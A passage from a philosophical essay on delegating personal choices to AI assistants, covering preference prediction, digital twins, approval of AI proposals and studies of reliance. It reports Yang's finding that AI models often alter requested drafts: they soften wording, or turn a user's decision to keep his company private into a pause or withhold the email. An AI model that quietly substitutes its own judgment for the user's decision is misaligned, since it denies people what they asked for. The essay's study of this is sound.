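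In "The Control Premium" (2014), David Owens, Zachary Grossman and Ryan Fackler let participants bet on either themselves or a partner to answer a quiz question correctly. Given their own estimates of who would be right, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they had cared only about money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. On average, they were willing to give up between 8% and 15% of their expected earnings to stay in control.

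These results count against the view that people want only good outcomes, but they don't refute Valdman. People may value control even if it isn't valuable, as they may value a lucky number. The premium is also modest. Someone who would give up 15% to decide for herself should hand over the decision when the expected gain is 30%, and a good agent may offer that for some purchases. Both experiments also involved small sums and another person rather than an AI, and people betting on their own quiz answers probably felt some pride as well as the pleasure of control.

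Wheeler and colleagues surveyed people on how much they wanted an AI to do, with each respondent rating nine of 45 tasks. The average was about 2.1 out of 4, or "a moderate amount". Communication (2.37) scored just below travel. Creative work (1.93) and physical health (1.95) were near the bottom, though still well above emotional support.

The researchers also estimated how each attitude was related to wanting more automation, holding the others constant. Trust in the AI had by far the strongest association. Desired automation was about 1.9 points higher with complete trust than with no trust. It was about 0.3 points lower among people most worried that life would become less exciting or fulfilling than among those least worried. Whether a task affected a person's long-term well-being or identity made no detectable difference.

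That last result is surprising if people share Raz's view that some matters are theirs to decide. People seem mostly to ask whether the AI would do the job well. But the estimates adjust for the broad area of life, so they don't capture people's reluctance to automate a whole area such as emotional support. The questions were also hypothetical, and few of the tasks involved the kind of choice that Raz's condition would most plausibly protect. None concerned finding a partner, and the nearest to a career decision was help with job applications. The survey grouped picking films with tasks such as adjusting the heating and checking for gas leaks. With fewer than 60 ratings per task on average, the researchers didn't compare tasks with one another.

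Respondents also distinguished between having an AI carry out a task and having it make the decision. One wanted an AI to find and coordinate appointment times but to ask before confirming any. Of the written answers about scheduling appointments, 77% asked the AI to carry out the task, while 92% of those about emotional distress asked for help or company. Respondents trusted a human and an AI working together (3.43 out of 5) more than an AI alone (3.02), and about as much as a human alone (3.41).

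### Anthropic's rule on reliance

Developers have to settle some of this in advance, because a chatbot can't work through Raz's arguments each time someone asks it for a decision. The constitution that Anthropic published in 2026 to guide its AI model, Claude, treats reliance as acceptable if the person would endorse it on reflection. For example, someone may ask for a piece of code without wanting to learn to write it. The case is different if they have said they want to improve their own skills, or if Claude can reasonably infer that the dependence is bad for them. Under the constitution, Claude should give emotional support to someone who relies on it for that, while encouraging them to have other sources of support.

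This is a procedural test like those Frankfurt and Watson proposed, but applied to a relationship instead of a desire. It gives sensible answers in easy cases. Noreen would endorse letting an agent compare laptops, but not an assistant that kept her up until one in the morning, however often she came back to it. A rule based on how much people use a product would count both as successes.

The rule works less well for someone who has handed over almost every choice. If Noreen became as deferential to her assistant as Hill's contented wife is to her husband, she would still satisfy the rule, because on reflection she would endorse the arrangement. On Raz's view, she may have given up decisions she ought to have made herself, but a rule based on her endorsement doesn't account for that.

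This gets worse over time. The Cosmos Institute's *In Defense of Self-Direction* attributes to Mill the view that people value autonomy more as they develop it and less when it goes unused. If he is right, the longer Noreen relies on an assistant, the more readily she will endorse relying on it. Asking her before the habit forms would help, though her answer then shouldn't bind her forever. A stricter version of the rule, drawing on Christman, would test whether she would endorse the reliance if she knew how it had grown, what she could no longer do without it, and who was earning money from it.

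The other difficulty is that the model has to guess whether Noreen wants to learn or to delegate. If it wrongly concludes that she would rather learn, it will lecture her about processors when she wanted a laptop, which is Sunstein's choice-requiring paternalism. If it too readily assumes that she wants to delegate, she drifts into dependence, and a company that charges for use has some reason to prefer that mistake. The model could often avoid guessing by asking, in one sentence, whether she wants it to choose or to help her choose. This would leave the decision about delegating to her, at least at the outset.

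### Which of the four choices can Noreen hand over?

The table applies each view to Noreen's four choices. Several entries are extrapolations, because Raz doesn't list the matters people should decide for themselves, and Valdman questions the value of self-government more than he offers a rule for delegating.

| View | Laptop | Evening viewing | Partner | Career |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dworkin | Yes, if she accepts the arrangement on reflection | Yes, but not to the present feed | Yes, on the same condition | Yes, on the same condition |
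| Sunstein | Yes, if she would rather not choose | Yes, if she asks for it | Yes, if she asks for it | Yes, if she asks for it |
| Valdman's doubt | Yes | Yes, if it follows her values | Yes, unless being chosen by her is part of the value | Yes, if it follows her values |
| Raz | Yes | Yes | The search, probably not the decision | Advice, probably not the decision |
| Nguyen | No objection | What to watch, not what to think of it | Outside his argument | Outside his argument |
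| McCord | Once, but not as a habit | Not as a habit | No | No |
| Danaher | Yes | Yes, unless she enjoys choosing | Sorting profiles, with care over messages | The paperwork, and some of the research |
| Anthropic's rule | Yes | Not to the present feed | Whatever she would endorse | Whatever she would endorse |

Under every view, she can delegate the laptop purchase at least once, unless she has a commitment that the agent doesn't know about, such as buying only things she can repair. Even McCord calls the effect of a single delegated purchase trivial. His worry about habits would carry more weight if she delegated every purchase for ten years.

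Delegating the choice of what to watch in the evening is also acceptable on most views, but she didn't choose to delegate it to her current feed. She could choose to delegate by telling an assistant on Sunday to line up two documentaries and a comedy for the week. She would then have decided what kind of evenings she wanted and left the picking to software. Dworkin and Sunstein would have little to object to, and Nguyen's concerns would apply only if she took her opinions from the star ratings.

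The views differ on delegating the choice of a partner because they differ on whether choosing is part of the relationship or only a way of finding one. Families that arrange marriages often do the searching and leave the couple a veto, and many of those couples come to love each other. That suggests that delegating the search does little harm. It doesn't suggest that Noreen could also delegate getting to know the man, because her attention to him is part of what the relationship would give him.

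The case for choosing the career herself depends less on the moment of choice than on what comes afterwards. A second-year teacher with thirty books left to mark needs a reason to carry on, and a chatbot's recommendation is a poor one. She can leave the comparison of courses, fees and grants to software without losing anything Raz or Danaher cares about. But she would do better to spend the week in a classroom herself, since it might change her mind, and no summary of other people's experience would tell her whether she likes the work.

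## If an AI predicts what someone would choose, is the choice theirs?

Noreen could spend a week of her holiday in a classroom to find out whether she likes teaching. Suppose her AI assistant has read years of her messages and predicts that she would do this, think it over until Easter and then apply for teacher training. It sends off the application tonight. The company that runs the assistant could argue that respecting a person's preferences means giving her what she would choose, so the assistant, having correctly predicted Noreen's choice, has respected her preferences and spared her months of worry.

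People accept this argument in small matters. Someone who orders a friend's usual coffee while the friend parks the car has done nothing wrong. But the argument assumes that software can predict what a particular person would choose, and that getting what one would have chosen is as good as choosing it.

### How well can software predict one person?

The best results so far come from surveys. In *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (2024), Park, Zou and colleagues had an AI interview 1,052 American adults for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They gave each transcript to a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the work) and had it answer 150 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, as that person would.

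Random guessing matched people's real answers 35% of the time, and giving everybody the most common answer matched 59.3%. A model that knew only each person's demographics matched 60.4%. Adding the interview raised this to 69.4%, and adding the person's answers to other survey questions raised it to 72.8%. When the participants answered the same questions two weeks later, they repeated their earlier answers 79.5% of the time. The best simulation therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between the demographic model and people's own consistency.

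An earlier version of the study reported a figure of 85%. According to *Identity from the Outside* (2026), this was a percentage of the participants' own consistency, so if people repeat about 80 answers in 100, it corresponds to 68 answers in 100, not 85.

The interviews and surveys did not help the model predict choices about real money. Participants played five games in which they decided, for example, how much of a sum to share with a stranger. The model's average error was 0.29 when it had all their interview and survey answers and 0.27 when it had only demographic facts. The participants' own second attempts differed from their first by 0.21. The result suggests that people's answers about themselves predict their other answers better than they predict what people will do with money, although these games are not much like shopping.

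A digital twin is a model that imitates one person using her own data. Some enthusiasts expect digital twins to negotiate, work and date on people's behalf. In *Twin-2K-500*, Toubia, Gui and Peng (2025) built a public dataset for making them by asking 2,058 Americans 500 questions about their personalities, finances and reasoning. In *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) invited the same people back for 19 new studies, gave their twins the same questions and compared 164 outcomes. Accuracy in the table measures how close the twins' answers were to the people's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and her twin answers 6, the twin scores 0.833, so these scores aren't comparable with the percentages for the General Social Survey. The correlation shows whether people who gave higher answers had twins who also gave higher answers.

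| What the model knew about the person | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Her answers to over 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, with no model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Hundreds of a person's answers made the twins no more accurate than 14 demographic facts did. The difference in accuracy was 0.002, which could easily be chance. The person's answers did help the twins tell people apart, but the correlation was still weak, at 0.197. The twins' answers were also closer to those of a model that knew nothing about the person than to the person's own. Newer models may do better, although GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro did not beat the older GPT-4.1 overall.

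Some of the twins' mistakes would matter a great deal to someone whose AI agent relied on a twin. The twins objected less to online targeting than their human counterparts did and were more willing to accept algorithms in hiring. They also reported using Netflix and TikTok less, and were more likely to choose what to watch in order to influence later recommendations. A twin of Noreen might agree to share data that she would keep private, and it might already treat her as someone who watches documentaries.

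Differences between the tests may explain part of the gap between the two sets of results. Park and colleagues removed survey questions that overlapped with the interviews, but they still predicted attitudes from a broad account of a person's attitudes. Peng and colleagues used many new tasks, such as rating the creativity of ideas, which are closer to what an agent would face. *From Survey Histories to Interpretable Digital Twins* (2026) reports an improvement in twins built from the Twin-2K-500 data. Working out which earlier answers bear on each new question raised the share of exact matches from about 57% to 62% for a small model. Better methods help, but a shopping agent that was wrong 38% of the time would still often buy things Noreen wouldn't have chosen.

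Dating choices are harder still to predict. Samantha Joel, Paul Eastwick and Eli Finkel tested this with speed dating in *Is Romantic Desire Predictable?* (2017). Before the event, participants reported on more than 100 of their own traits and preferences. From these answers, machine learning could partly predict who tended to like the people they met, and whom others tended to like. It could not predict which particular pairs would like each other more than these general tendencies implied. This suggests that an app could show Noreen popular men first, but could not pick out the man she would like more than other women do. However, the study covered only first attraction, and apps also have records of messages and replies, which might improve their predictions.

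### Patients who can't be asked

Doctors sometimes have to treat people who can't say what they want, so medicine has the most developed version of the argument. In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor, a program that would use the preferences of similar people to estimate what an incapacitated patient would choose. *AI-assisted rational decision-making* (Villiger, 2026) describes a personalised version, later proposed by Brian Earp and colleagues, that would also use the patient's emails, blog posts and social media.

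Karlan imagines a doctor, Dahlia, who has an unconscious patient and can't reach the family. A predictor indicates that the patient would want aggressive treatment, so Dahlia gives it and saves the patient's life. When the patient wakes, she says she would rather not have faced the painful complications ahead of her. Karlan thinks the treatment violated the patient's autonomy, though Dahlia had no better way of learning her wishes and is blameless. He adds that Dahlia may reasonably regret the treatment, because she is deeply committed to respecting what her patients want.

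Such a predictor would be wrong most often about people whose wishes are unusual for their group. If 70 of every 100 patients with a certain profile would want the treatment, a predictor that always recommends it for that profile is right about those 70 and wrong about the other 30. Personal data might identify some of the 30, but the digital twin results suggest that models given a lot of personal data still rely heavily on demographic patterns.

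Even so, using a predictor may be the best option for an unconscious patient. Her actual choice isn't available, and a guess based on evidence is better than one based on the doctor's own tastes. The case for using one is much weaker when the person can answer. Villiger reports that some ethicists would let conscious patients who are unsure consult the predictor, which seems harmless. But one of them, Schwan, suggests that it might even "help justify overruling a capacitated patient's decision" if that decision goes against her deeper commitments. Doctors would then be using the prediction to override an answer the patient had given, rather than to fill in for a missing one.

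Suppose a neighbour correctly predicts that Noreen would lend him her ladder, and takes it while she is at work. He was right about her preference, but he still needed her permission. She could have given it in advance by telling him to borrow the ladder whenever he likes. Similarly, an AI agent may buy her usual washing powder if she has told it to use its judgment. Her permission makes the purchase acceptable, and the accuracy of the prediction only determines whether she will be pleased with it. An agent that sends an application for her without permission lacks this justification, even if it correctly predicts that she would have sent it.

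### Doyle's objection and two users who learned from a feed

The philosopher Casey Doyle objects to relying on predictions about one's own mind even when they are accurate. Brown, who disagrees with him, uses Doyle's example of a health band that estimates its wearer's emotions from her tone of voice. It would be odd for the wearer to say she is angry on the basis of the band's estimate. Doyle thinks that leaving such questions to algorithms is "to surrender the job of making up our own minds". He also objects that the algorithms judge individuals by their group, as insurers do when they charge every 23-year-old male driver the same premium. People feel entitled to be exceptions to generalisations about their group, because what they believe, want and intend is up to them.

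This argument is stronger for intentions than for emotions. Noreen could learn from a band that she is angry before she notices it herself, much as she might from a friend. But she can't find out in the same way whether she intends to become a teacher. She has to think about classrooms, pay and children, and make up her mind. If she instead said, "I'll apply, because the software gives it an 85% chance," she would be treating her decision as if it were someone else's.

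Brown replies with the case of Hao, a bisexual man in his forties who has been with his wife since his early twenties. His feed shows him so much content aimed at LGBTQ+ people that he starts to think about his bisexuality, which had faded into the background, and wants to explore it. Similarly, the BBC journalist Ellie House realised that she was bisexual after Netflix and Spotify kept suggesting series and playlists with lesbian or bisexual themes. The recommendations prompted both of them to think about their sexuality, but they reached their own answers rather than deferring to the software.

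Brown also thinks it can be rational to draw conclusions about oneself from facts about similar people. For example, someone deciding whether to have a child may sensibly find out how parenthood has suited people like her.

Brown and Doyle disagree less than they seem to, because Doyle restricts his argument to pure deference, where a person takes the algorithm's output at face value. Hao's defence depends on his having thought about what he saw. When an assistant applies for teacher training on Noreen's behalf, that step is missing, so Brown's reply doesn't cover the case.

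Even someone who reflects on her recommendations can go wrong. Farah grew up in a conservative Muslim family and now thinks of herself as a progressive Muslim. Her feed keeps showing her content for conservative Muslim women, so she decides that she must be behaving like one and starts seeing less of her relatives. But the feed may have chosen the content only because she lives in Whitechapel, a part of London with many Muslims. Farah would then be pulling away from her family to escape a trait she doesn't have. Hao could be wrong about his feed too, since he might simply live in a gay neighbourhood, but he already knew that he was bisexual. A recommendation is a much better source of self-knowledge if it comes with its reason. If a recommender tells someone to take a job because she'd be a good manager, she can check that reason against her own experience.

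### Which self should the prediction serve?

Noreen would choose one thing tonight, another if she planned her week on Sunday, and perhaps a third if she were already the person she hopes to become. A system can therefore predict her next click perfectly and still base its recommendations on the wrong one of these preferences.

Lang's personalised adviser would keep two models of its user, one of her as she is and one of the person she wants to be, and give advice that narrows the gap. But people change their minds about who they want to be, which creates what Lang calls the Anchoring Problem. The adviser can "drop anchor" and hold her to the values she started with, which may keep her from growing. Or it can "chase the horizon" and follow whatever she now says she aspires to, which may indulge every passing excuse.

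Suppose the adviser reminds Noreen that she wanted to watch the Dust Bowl documentary, and she replies that she doesn't care about such things. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start. She may have changed. Or she may still care, but be talking herself out of it because she is tired and the clips are easier.

Lang suggests some ways to tell these apart:

- If she says she has *never* cared, the model was probably wrong. If she says she *no longer* cares, she has probably changed.
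- A large and sudden change with little explanation should need more justification than a small one.
- If she feels she has let herself down, she is probably making excuses. If the old goal now feels foreign to her, the change is probably real.

Lang admits that these signs can mislead. Huckleberry Finn feels guilty about helping Jim escape from slavery, but his guilt comes from the bad values he was brought up with. His action shows better values that he doesn't yet endorse. An adviser that treated guilt as a sign of weakness would have told him to turn Jim in.

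When the evidence is unclear, Lang would have the adviser leave its models unchanged until it learns more. In the meantime, the adviser would keep advising the old Noreen, so this caution isn't neutral. The adviser would do better to tell her it is unsure and give an answer for each version of her.

### When there is no answer to predict

Villiger divides choices into easy, hard and transformative ones. In an easy choice, a person can in principle rank her options by how much value she expects from them. Prediction works best for these choices, especially when the options are alike. Software can learn from thousands of examples how someone chooses between two films, but it has far fewer examples of people choosing between a film and cleaning the bathroom. Noreen's choice of laptop is easy in this sense, though it may take her a long time.

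The philosopher Ruth Chang thinks that in a hard choice, neither option is better and the two aren't equally good. She calls such options "on a par". Suppose Noreen can't decide between teaching and staying at the optician's. If the two were exactly equal, another $100 a year at the optician's would settle the matter. If the extra money leaves her just as torn, they aren't equal. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can commit to one, and that this commitment gives her a new reason to choose it. The person can also drift, picking one without committing to it.

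Villiger points out that software can hardly detect from behaviour that someone finds two options on a par. If she finds tennis and football on a par and commits to tennis, she will keep choosing it, as if she had always preferred it. If she drifts instead, she may switch between them, as if she didn't care. A predictor would treat both as easy choices and miss her chance to decide which one to stand behind. Villiger suggests programming AI systems to flag choices that may be of this kind, such as those in which the values at stake differ in kind and neither clearly outweighs the other.

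Noreen's sister might still be certain that Noreen will choose teaching, and she might be right. But if Chang is right, nothing made teaching the better option for Noreen until she committed to it. An assistant that enrolled her because it predicted this choice would give her the job without the reason that committing to it would have given her. Queloz has this worry about personalised advisers. Lang quotes his complaint that such a system "seeks to predict what the agent must decide", and replies that an adviser that reasons with its user leaves the decision to her.

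Villiger agrees that AI can help with commitment. If a chatbot writes that teaching would let Noreen watch children come to understand something, she can recognise this as a reason that matters to her and make it her own. If she only obeys the chatbot, she hasn't committed to anything. Some philosophers reject Chang's account and think hard choices are hard because people don't know enough. On that view, one option may be better, and software might help to find it.

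Transformative choices raise another difficulty. L. A. Paul argued in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't know what some experiences are like until they have had them, and that these experiences may also change what they value. In the standard example, someone without children can't tell by imagining parenthood how much she would value it. Even if she could, she would still have to decide whether to go by her current values or the ones she would have afterwards.

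Richard Pettigrew thinks that she can still choose rationally. He would have her use evidence about people like herself, and in *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019) he proposes giving weight to the values of her past, present and future selves. Suppose Noreen rates life at the optician's at 6 out of 10, and would go on doing so. Among people like her who retrained, 60% rate teaching at 9 and 40% rate it at 2, for an average of 6.2. If only her later values count, teaching wins narrowly. But today she would rate teaching at 5. If her present view has weight w, and past selves are left out to keep things simple, teaching scores

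5w + 6.2(1 − w) = 6.2 − 1.2w

This is above 6 only if w is less than one sixth. Better software could improve the estimates of 60% and 40%, but it can't determine the right value of w, because how much a person's present preferences should count against her future ones is, as Villiger says, a normative question.

Paul also objects that other people's ratings give the value of an experience for the average member of a group, so someone who relies on them is choosing by values that aren't her own. Villiger argues that a personalised predictor doesn't avoid this. It might count how many baby videos a woman watches, but it can learn nothing from the count without a generalisation drawn from other people, such as "people who watch more baby videos value parenthood more". It could instead use a pattern from her own life, for example that things she writes about warmly usually turn out well for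 her, but she has never tried parenthood, so the pattern may not apply.

Villiger's conclusion that AI can't make a transformative choice rational seems too strong. Any forecast about something new has to generalise from other cases, and if 40% of people like Noreen regret retraining, she has a good reason to hesitate, even though the figure isn't about her alone. Retraining is also less transformative than parenthood, since she can try it for a week and go back to fitting glasses. Some people have proposed that users should talk to simulations of their future selves, but Villiger doubts this would help more than talking to a real person who was much like the user before going through the experience. For Noreen, that would be an optician who became a teacher.

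### Predictions that make themselves true

A prediction can also change the choice being predicted. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (Bauer and Gill, 2023) reports an experiment with five conditions and real incentives, in which people learned that an algorithm had scored them and that someone had been able to use the score in a decision affecting them. Their behaviour moved towards the scores, even though the scores were fundamentally wrong.

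Bauer and Gill explain this effect partly by anchoring, which also distorts film ratings. A score also gives people an excuse. For example, a new employee might learn that an algorithm had predicted he would perform badly and that his manager knew this when she hired him. He may conclude that she doesn't expect much and make less effort. When the decision-maker overrode the score, the effect appeared only if the score came from an algorithm rather than a human expert.

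The experiment concerned scores that other people use to judge someone, so it may overstate what happens when software predicts a person's own tastes and nobody is judging her. But Lang worries that even then, a user who thinks her adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about herself and then live up to it.

Predictions also look more accurate than they are when people follow them, as with copied star ratings. Suppose 100 people are undecided about applying to teach, and 50 would apply if left alone. A chatbot tells all 100 that they are likely to apply, which persuades 20 of the other 50. The chatbot's prediction is then right for 70% of them, even though it had no information about any of them. To measure how well it can predict people's choices, researchers would have to keep its predictions secret until people had decided. The tests of digital twins avoid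 this problem because they compare simulated answers with answers people gave on their own.

An agent that acts on its predictions makes this kind of test impossible. If Noreen's assistant sends the application tonight, she may get an interview and attend because it is already in her calendar. She may then accept the place because turning it down would be awkward. The assistant's records will show a correct prediction, even if a week in a classroom would have changed her mind.

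## What remains of choosing when a person only approves an AI's proposals?

An assistant that applies for teacher training without telling Noreen has made the decision for her. A company can easily avoid this by having the assistant fill in the form and wait for her to press "confirm", as ChatGPT Wallet already does for purchases, so that she gives permission each time. But if she presses "confirm" for the application, the laptop, the evening's films and the first message to a man on the dating app, and almost never presses anything else, it is hard to say what she contributes to these choices.

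The blogger Scott Alexander (2012), in *Clarity didn't work, trying mysterianism*, told a fable about a life like this, now known as "The Whispering Earring". A topaz earring whispers advice to its wearer. It always begins by advising her to take it off, and never repeats this if she ignores it. It then advises her on major life decisions, later on bedtimes and breakfast, and eventually on individual muscle movements. Its advice isn't always the best possible, but it is always better than what she would have thought of, and it serves her happiness rather than any purpose of its own. None of the 274 recorded wearers regretted following the advice, and everyone who disobeyed it regretted doing so. Most wearers end up rich and loved. When they die, the priests who prepare their bodies find that the thinking parts of their brains have wasted away.

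The wearer's brain damage in "The Whispering Earring" makes the case against the earring too easy, as some of the story's first readers complained. The breakfast example is more interesting. The earring names a dish that turns out to be exactly what the wearer wanted, though she hadn't known it, and she could have refused. One commenter imagined a subtler device, a pair of glasses that makes things seem appealing or unappealing according to their consequences. Salad tastes wonderful, swindlers look like swindlers, and people pitching bad career moves have annoying voices. The wearer makes every choice herself and feels that she does. Software that learns to present the right things attractively resembles the glasses more than the earring.

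People approve things all day without losing themselves, so the worry needs an argument. It goes roughly like this.

1. An approver only accepts or rejects what an AI proposes.
2. What she ends up with therefore depends on what it proposes.
3. When the proposals are good and frequent, she stops checking them.
4. Her approvals teach the system what to propose, and they teach her what she likes.
5. Preferences that she has never tested against alternatives are not her own.

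If all five are true, an approver's preferences gradually stop being her own, and good software makes this worse, because bad proposals would at least keep her alert. McCord also argues that good advice from choice engines makes people dependent, but he worries about their ability to judge, while this argument concerns what they want.

### The power to say no

The approver described by Feng and colleagues can refuse a proposal and get another, so she has more power than it may seem. Suppose the assistant proposes the five laptops, A to E, one at a time in random order, and Noreen accepts only her two favourites, A and B. She always ends up with one of them, after two proposals on average. If she instead accepts the first proposal, she is as likely to get E as A.

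So the proposals determine the result only if she has no standard of her own or doesn't apply it. An assistant could still leave A and B out, but that problem concerns who controls her options, and it would arise even if she compared them all carefully. The rest of the argument is about whether approving proposals weakens her standard or her habit of using it.

### How often do people say yes?

The best-known approval rate comes from Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent. The company's engineers reported in 2026 that users approve 93% of its requests to run a command or change a file, and worried that people stop paying attention to what they approve. Separate Anthropic research that year found that new users let the agent work without asking at all in about 20% of sessions, and very experienced users in over 40%.

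But careful checking would also produce a 93% approval rate if 7 requests in 100 were bad. Someone who refused 7 in 100 at random would have the same approval rate and usually catch none of the bad ones. The same research found that experienced users interrupted the agent more often than new users did, in about 9% of turns against 5%. They may have stopped checking every step and instead watched the work and stepped in. Most of these requests concern whether a command is safe, which has little to do with what the user wants.

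To find out whether people check an AI's proposals, a researcher has to include a wrong one. Yang (2026) did this in *When History Overrides Intent*, with 360 American adults who managed an imaginary $10,000 investment in a startup. They picked their best reasons for investing and worked with an AI assistant on a letter urging others to join. Then the lead investor pulled out $6,000, all the participants chose to withdraw completely, and they asked the assistant for a letter cancelling the investment. Yang had scripted everything the assistant wrote. One group received the letter they had asked for. Another received a letter that only suspended the investment, and nothing marked the change. In the other groups, the assistant first questioned the decision or asked whether participants wanted its view, and wrote the letter if they repeated the request. Participants couldn't edit a letter themselves,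 but they could send it, ask for changes or decide not to send it.

| What the assistant did | Sent a cancellation | Sent a suspension | Sent nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrote the cancellation | 88% | 0% | 12% |
| Wrote a suspension without mentioning it | 12% | 75% | 13% |
| Asked whether they wanted its view first | 61% | 0% | 39% |
| Questioned the decision, citing their earlier reasons | 47% | 0% | 53% |
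| Questioned the decision in general terms | 55% | 0% | 45% |
| Openly resisted, citing their shared history | 60% | 0% | 40% |

Three quarters of the second group approved a letter that did something other than what they had asked for. They also thought the assistant had hardly questioned their decision, giving it 2.57 out of 7 on this, about the same as the group that got the right letter (2.52).

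This is weaker evidence that people don't check than it looks, because the decision to cancel was not firm. Even in the group that received the right letter, 43% said at the end that they would rather suspend the investment. Some of the people who sent the suspension letter may have read it and agreed with it. The clearest failures to check are the 11 people, out of 60, who sent the suspension letter and still said afterwards that they meant to cancel. No real money was at stake, which may have made everybody less careful.

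Real models sometimes alter what they are asked to write. Yang also had six of them advise an executive at length about a colleague he had removed, then had the executive reverse his position and ask for an email or announcement carrying out the new decision. Of the 197 documents the models delivered, 71 contained changes nobody had requested, mostly apologies and softer wording. In a harder test, a founder decided during the conversation to keep his company private and asked for an email telling the board. Only 9 of 90 responses did so, while 36 turned the decision into a pause or a delay and the rest withheld the email. Yang designed these conversations so that the user's current decision conflicted with his past, so they don't show how often this happens in ordinary use, but they do give a person approving an AI's drafts a reason to check for unrequested changes.

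### What saying yes does to a person

The system learns from approvals as it does from any other behavioural signal. Psychologists have studied two effects that bear on whether the person also learns from them.

*Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues, 2005) reports an experiment in which people looked at pairs of photographs of faces and chose the more attractive one. The experimenter then handed them the chosen photograph and asked for their reasons, but on some trials he used sleight of hand to give them the other photograph. People noticed at most about a quarter of these swaps. Many who missed a swap explained their "choice" by pointing to features that only the rejected face had. The researchers called this choice blindness. They repeated the experiment with supermarket shoppers tasting jam and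 smelling tea, who noticed no more than a third of the swaps. Even when the two jams were cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit, at most half noticed.

This casts doubt on Westlund's condition that a person owns a commitment if she can answer for it when challenged. Noreen might explain fluently why she wanted to message a certain man, even though the assistant had picked him and she had only tapped "send". Her reasons could be sincere and still have played no part in the choice. However, people in these experiments had little at stake, since picking a face had no lasting consequences for them.

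Accepting the wrong option can also change what a person prefers. In *Choice Blindness and Preference Change* (2014), Johansson, Hall and colleagues found that people who had accepted a face they had not chosen became more likely to choose it when they saw the same pair again.

The other effect has a longer and more disputed history. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm had people rate household goods and then choose between two of them. When they rated the goods again, they rated the chosen one higher and the rejected one lower. For decades psychologists took this to show that choosing changes preferences. In 2010, Keith Chen and Jane Risen pointed out that the ratings could move apart even if nobody's tastes had changed.

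Suppose Noreen rates two documentaries 5 out of 10, but ratings are rough, and she actually likes one at 5.5 and the other at 4.5. If she has to choose, she will probably pick the one she likes more, and if she then rates them again, she will on average give 5.5 and 4.5. Her choice revealed a difference that the first ratings had missed, but it did not cause the ratings to move apart. To account for this, researchers can have a control group rate everything twice before choosing and measure how far the ratings move apart without a choice.

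Choosing still seems to have some effect on preferences once researchers allow for choices that reflect existing tastes. In a 2021 meta-analysis of 43 studies designed to avoid this problem, Adi Enisman, Hila Shpitzer and Tali Kleiman found a moderate effect of about 0.4 standard deviations. In *Do Decisions Shape Preference?* (2010), Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan had people choose between holiday destinations that they believed were flashing past too quickly to see, so the choices couldn't reflect existing tastes. People's ratings of the places they had supposedly picked rose, but the ratings didn't change when a computer picked for them.

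An approver is somewhere between those two groups. Approving a film may do little to Noreen's taste if she thinks of it as the assistant's pick, which she allowed, and more if she thinks of it as her own. A message in the interface congratulating her on a great choice could therefore change her taste more than one saying that the software chose. This extrapolates from small experiments, but it would be easy to test. Half of a group could see "your pick" above each suggestion they accept and the other half "our pick", and everyone could rate the items again a month later.

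### Does a preference need testing?

The last step of the argument is false as it stands, because a preference can be a person's own even if she has never compared its object with alternatives. Someone who has eaten her grandmother's soup every Sunday, and never ordered anyone else's, can have a love for it that is entirely her own. Parents love their children without comparing them with alternatives. Mele's Athena, who comes into existence with her values complete, hasn't tested any of them either.

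A more plausible version of the argument is that a preference is doubtfully a person's own if she would lose it on meeting the alternatives, or if she has no way of meeting them. The woman on the dating app who stopped caring about singers can test her indifference by meeting one. An approver whose assistant handles everything may have fewer chances to run such a test, and choice blindness suggests that examining her own reasons is a poor substitute. This supports a weaker conclusion than the original argument did, namely that her preferences may well be her own but she has less evidence of it than she would like.

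This also helps with a defence of the earring in *contra the usual interpretation of the whispering earring*, a 2026 LessWrong essay arguing that nothing in the story shows the earring changing anyone's goals. The writer says it makes people better at reaching the goals they have, as his medication for attention deficit disorder does for him. He reads the earring's first piece of advice as something like informed consent, a warning to people who might regard what follows as a kind of death. If the wearer's memories, loves and judgments carry on, he sees no reason to mourn the brain tissue that produced them.

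The comparison with medication is imperfect because the writer says he endorses his medicated self even when he is off the drug, whereas a wearer who keeps the earring on never judges the change from outside it. A commenter also objects that if the chess champion Magnus Carlsen copied a computer's moves, he would win more games but play less chess. The writer replies that it depends on whether you want to win or to play. That is a fair reply for chess, where the rules define winning before the game starts. Noreen has no such rules for her evenings or her working life, and if she is still finding out what she wants, approving proposals may help determine the answer.

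### 1.5 million conversations

The largest study of this in practice is *Who's in Charge?*, in which Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from 12 to 19 December 2025. Two of the four researchers work for Anthropic, which makes Claude.

"Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage" defines a person as "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not true to her values, or her actions don't fit them. Values here are lasting principles, so a badly chosen film wouldn't count. Depending on someone or losing a skill is disempowering only if it leads to one of these three results. An approver whose assistant always acted on her values therefore need not be disempowered by this definition, however little she decided for herself.

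The researchers couldn't observe users' values, so they measured "disempowerment potential", meaning whether a conversation was of a kind that could lead to disempowerment. A language model rated each conversation from none to severe for three types of disempowerment.

- *Reality distortion*, such as confirming a user's doubtful belief that somebody is persecuting her.
- *Value judgment distortion*, where the user asks the AI to rule on who is right or whether she is a good person.
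- *Action distortion*, where she hands over decisions that involve her values. Asking "should I send this now?" is mild. Regularly delegating significant but isolated decisions is moderate, and handing over many decisions in different areas of life is severe.

Anthropic gives these approximate rates in its summary of the study.

| Potential for | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
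| Value judgment distortion | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Action distortion | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

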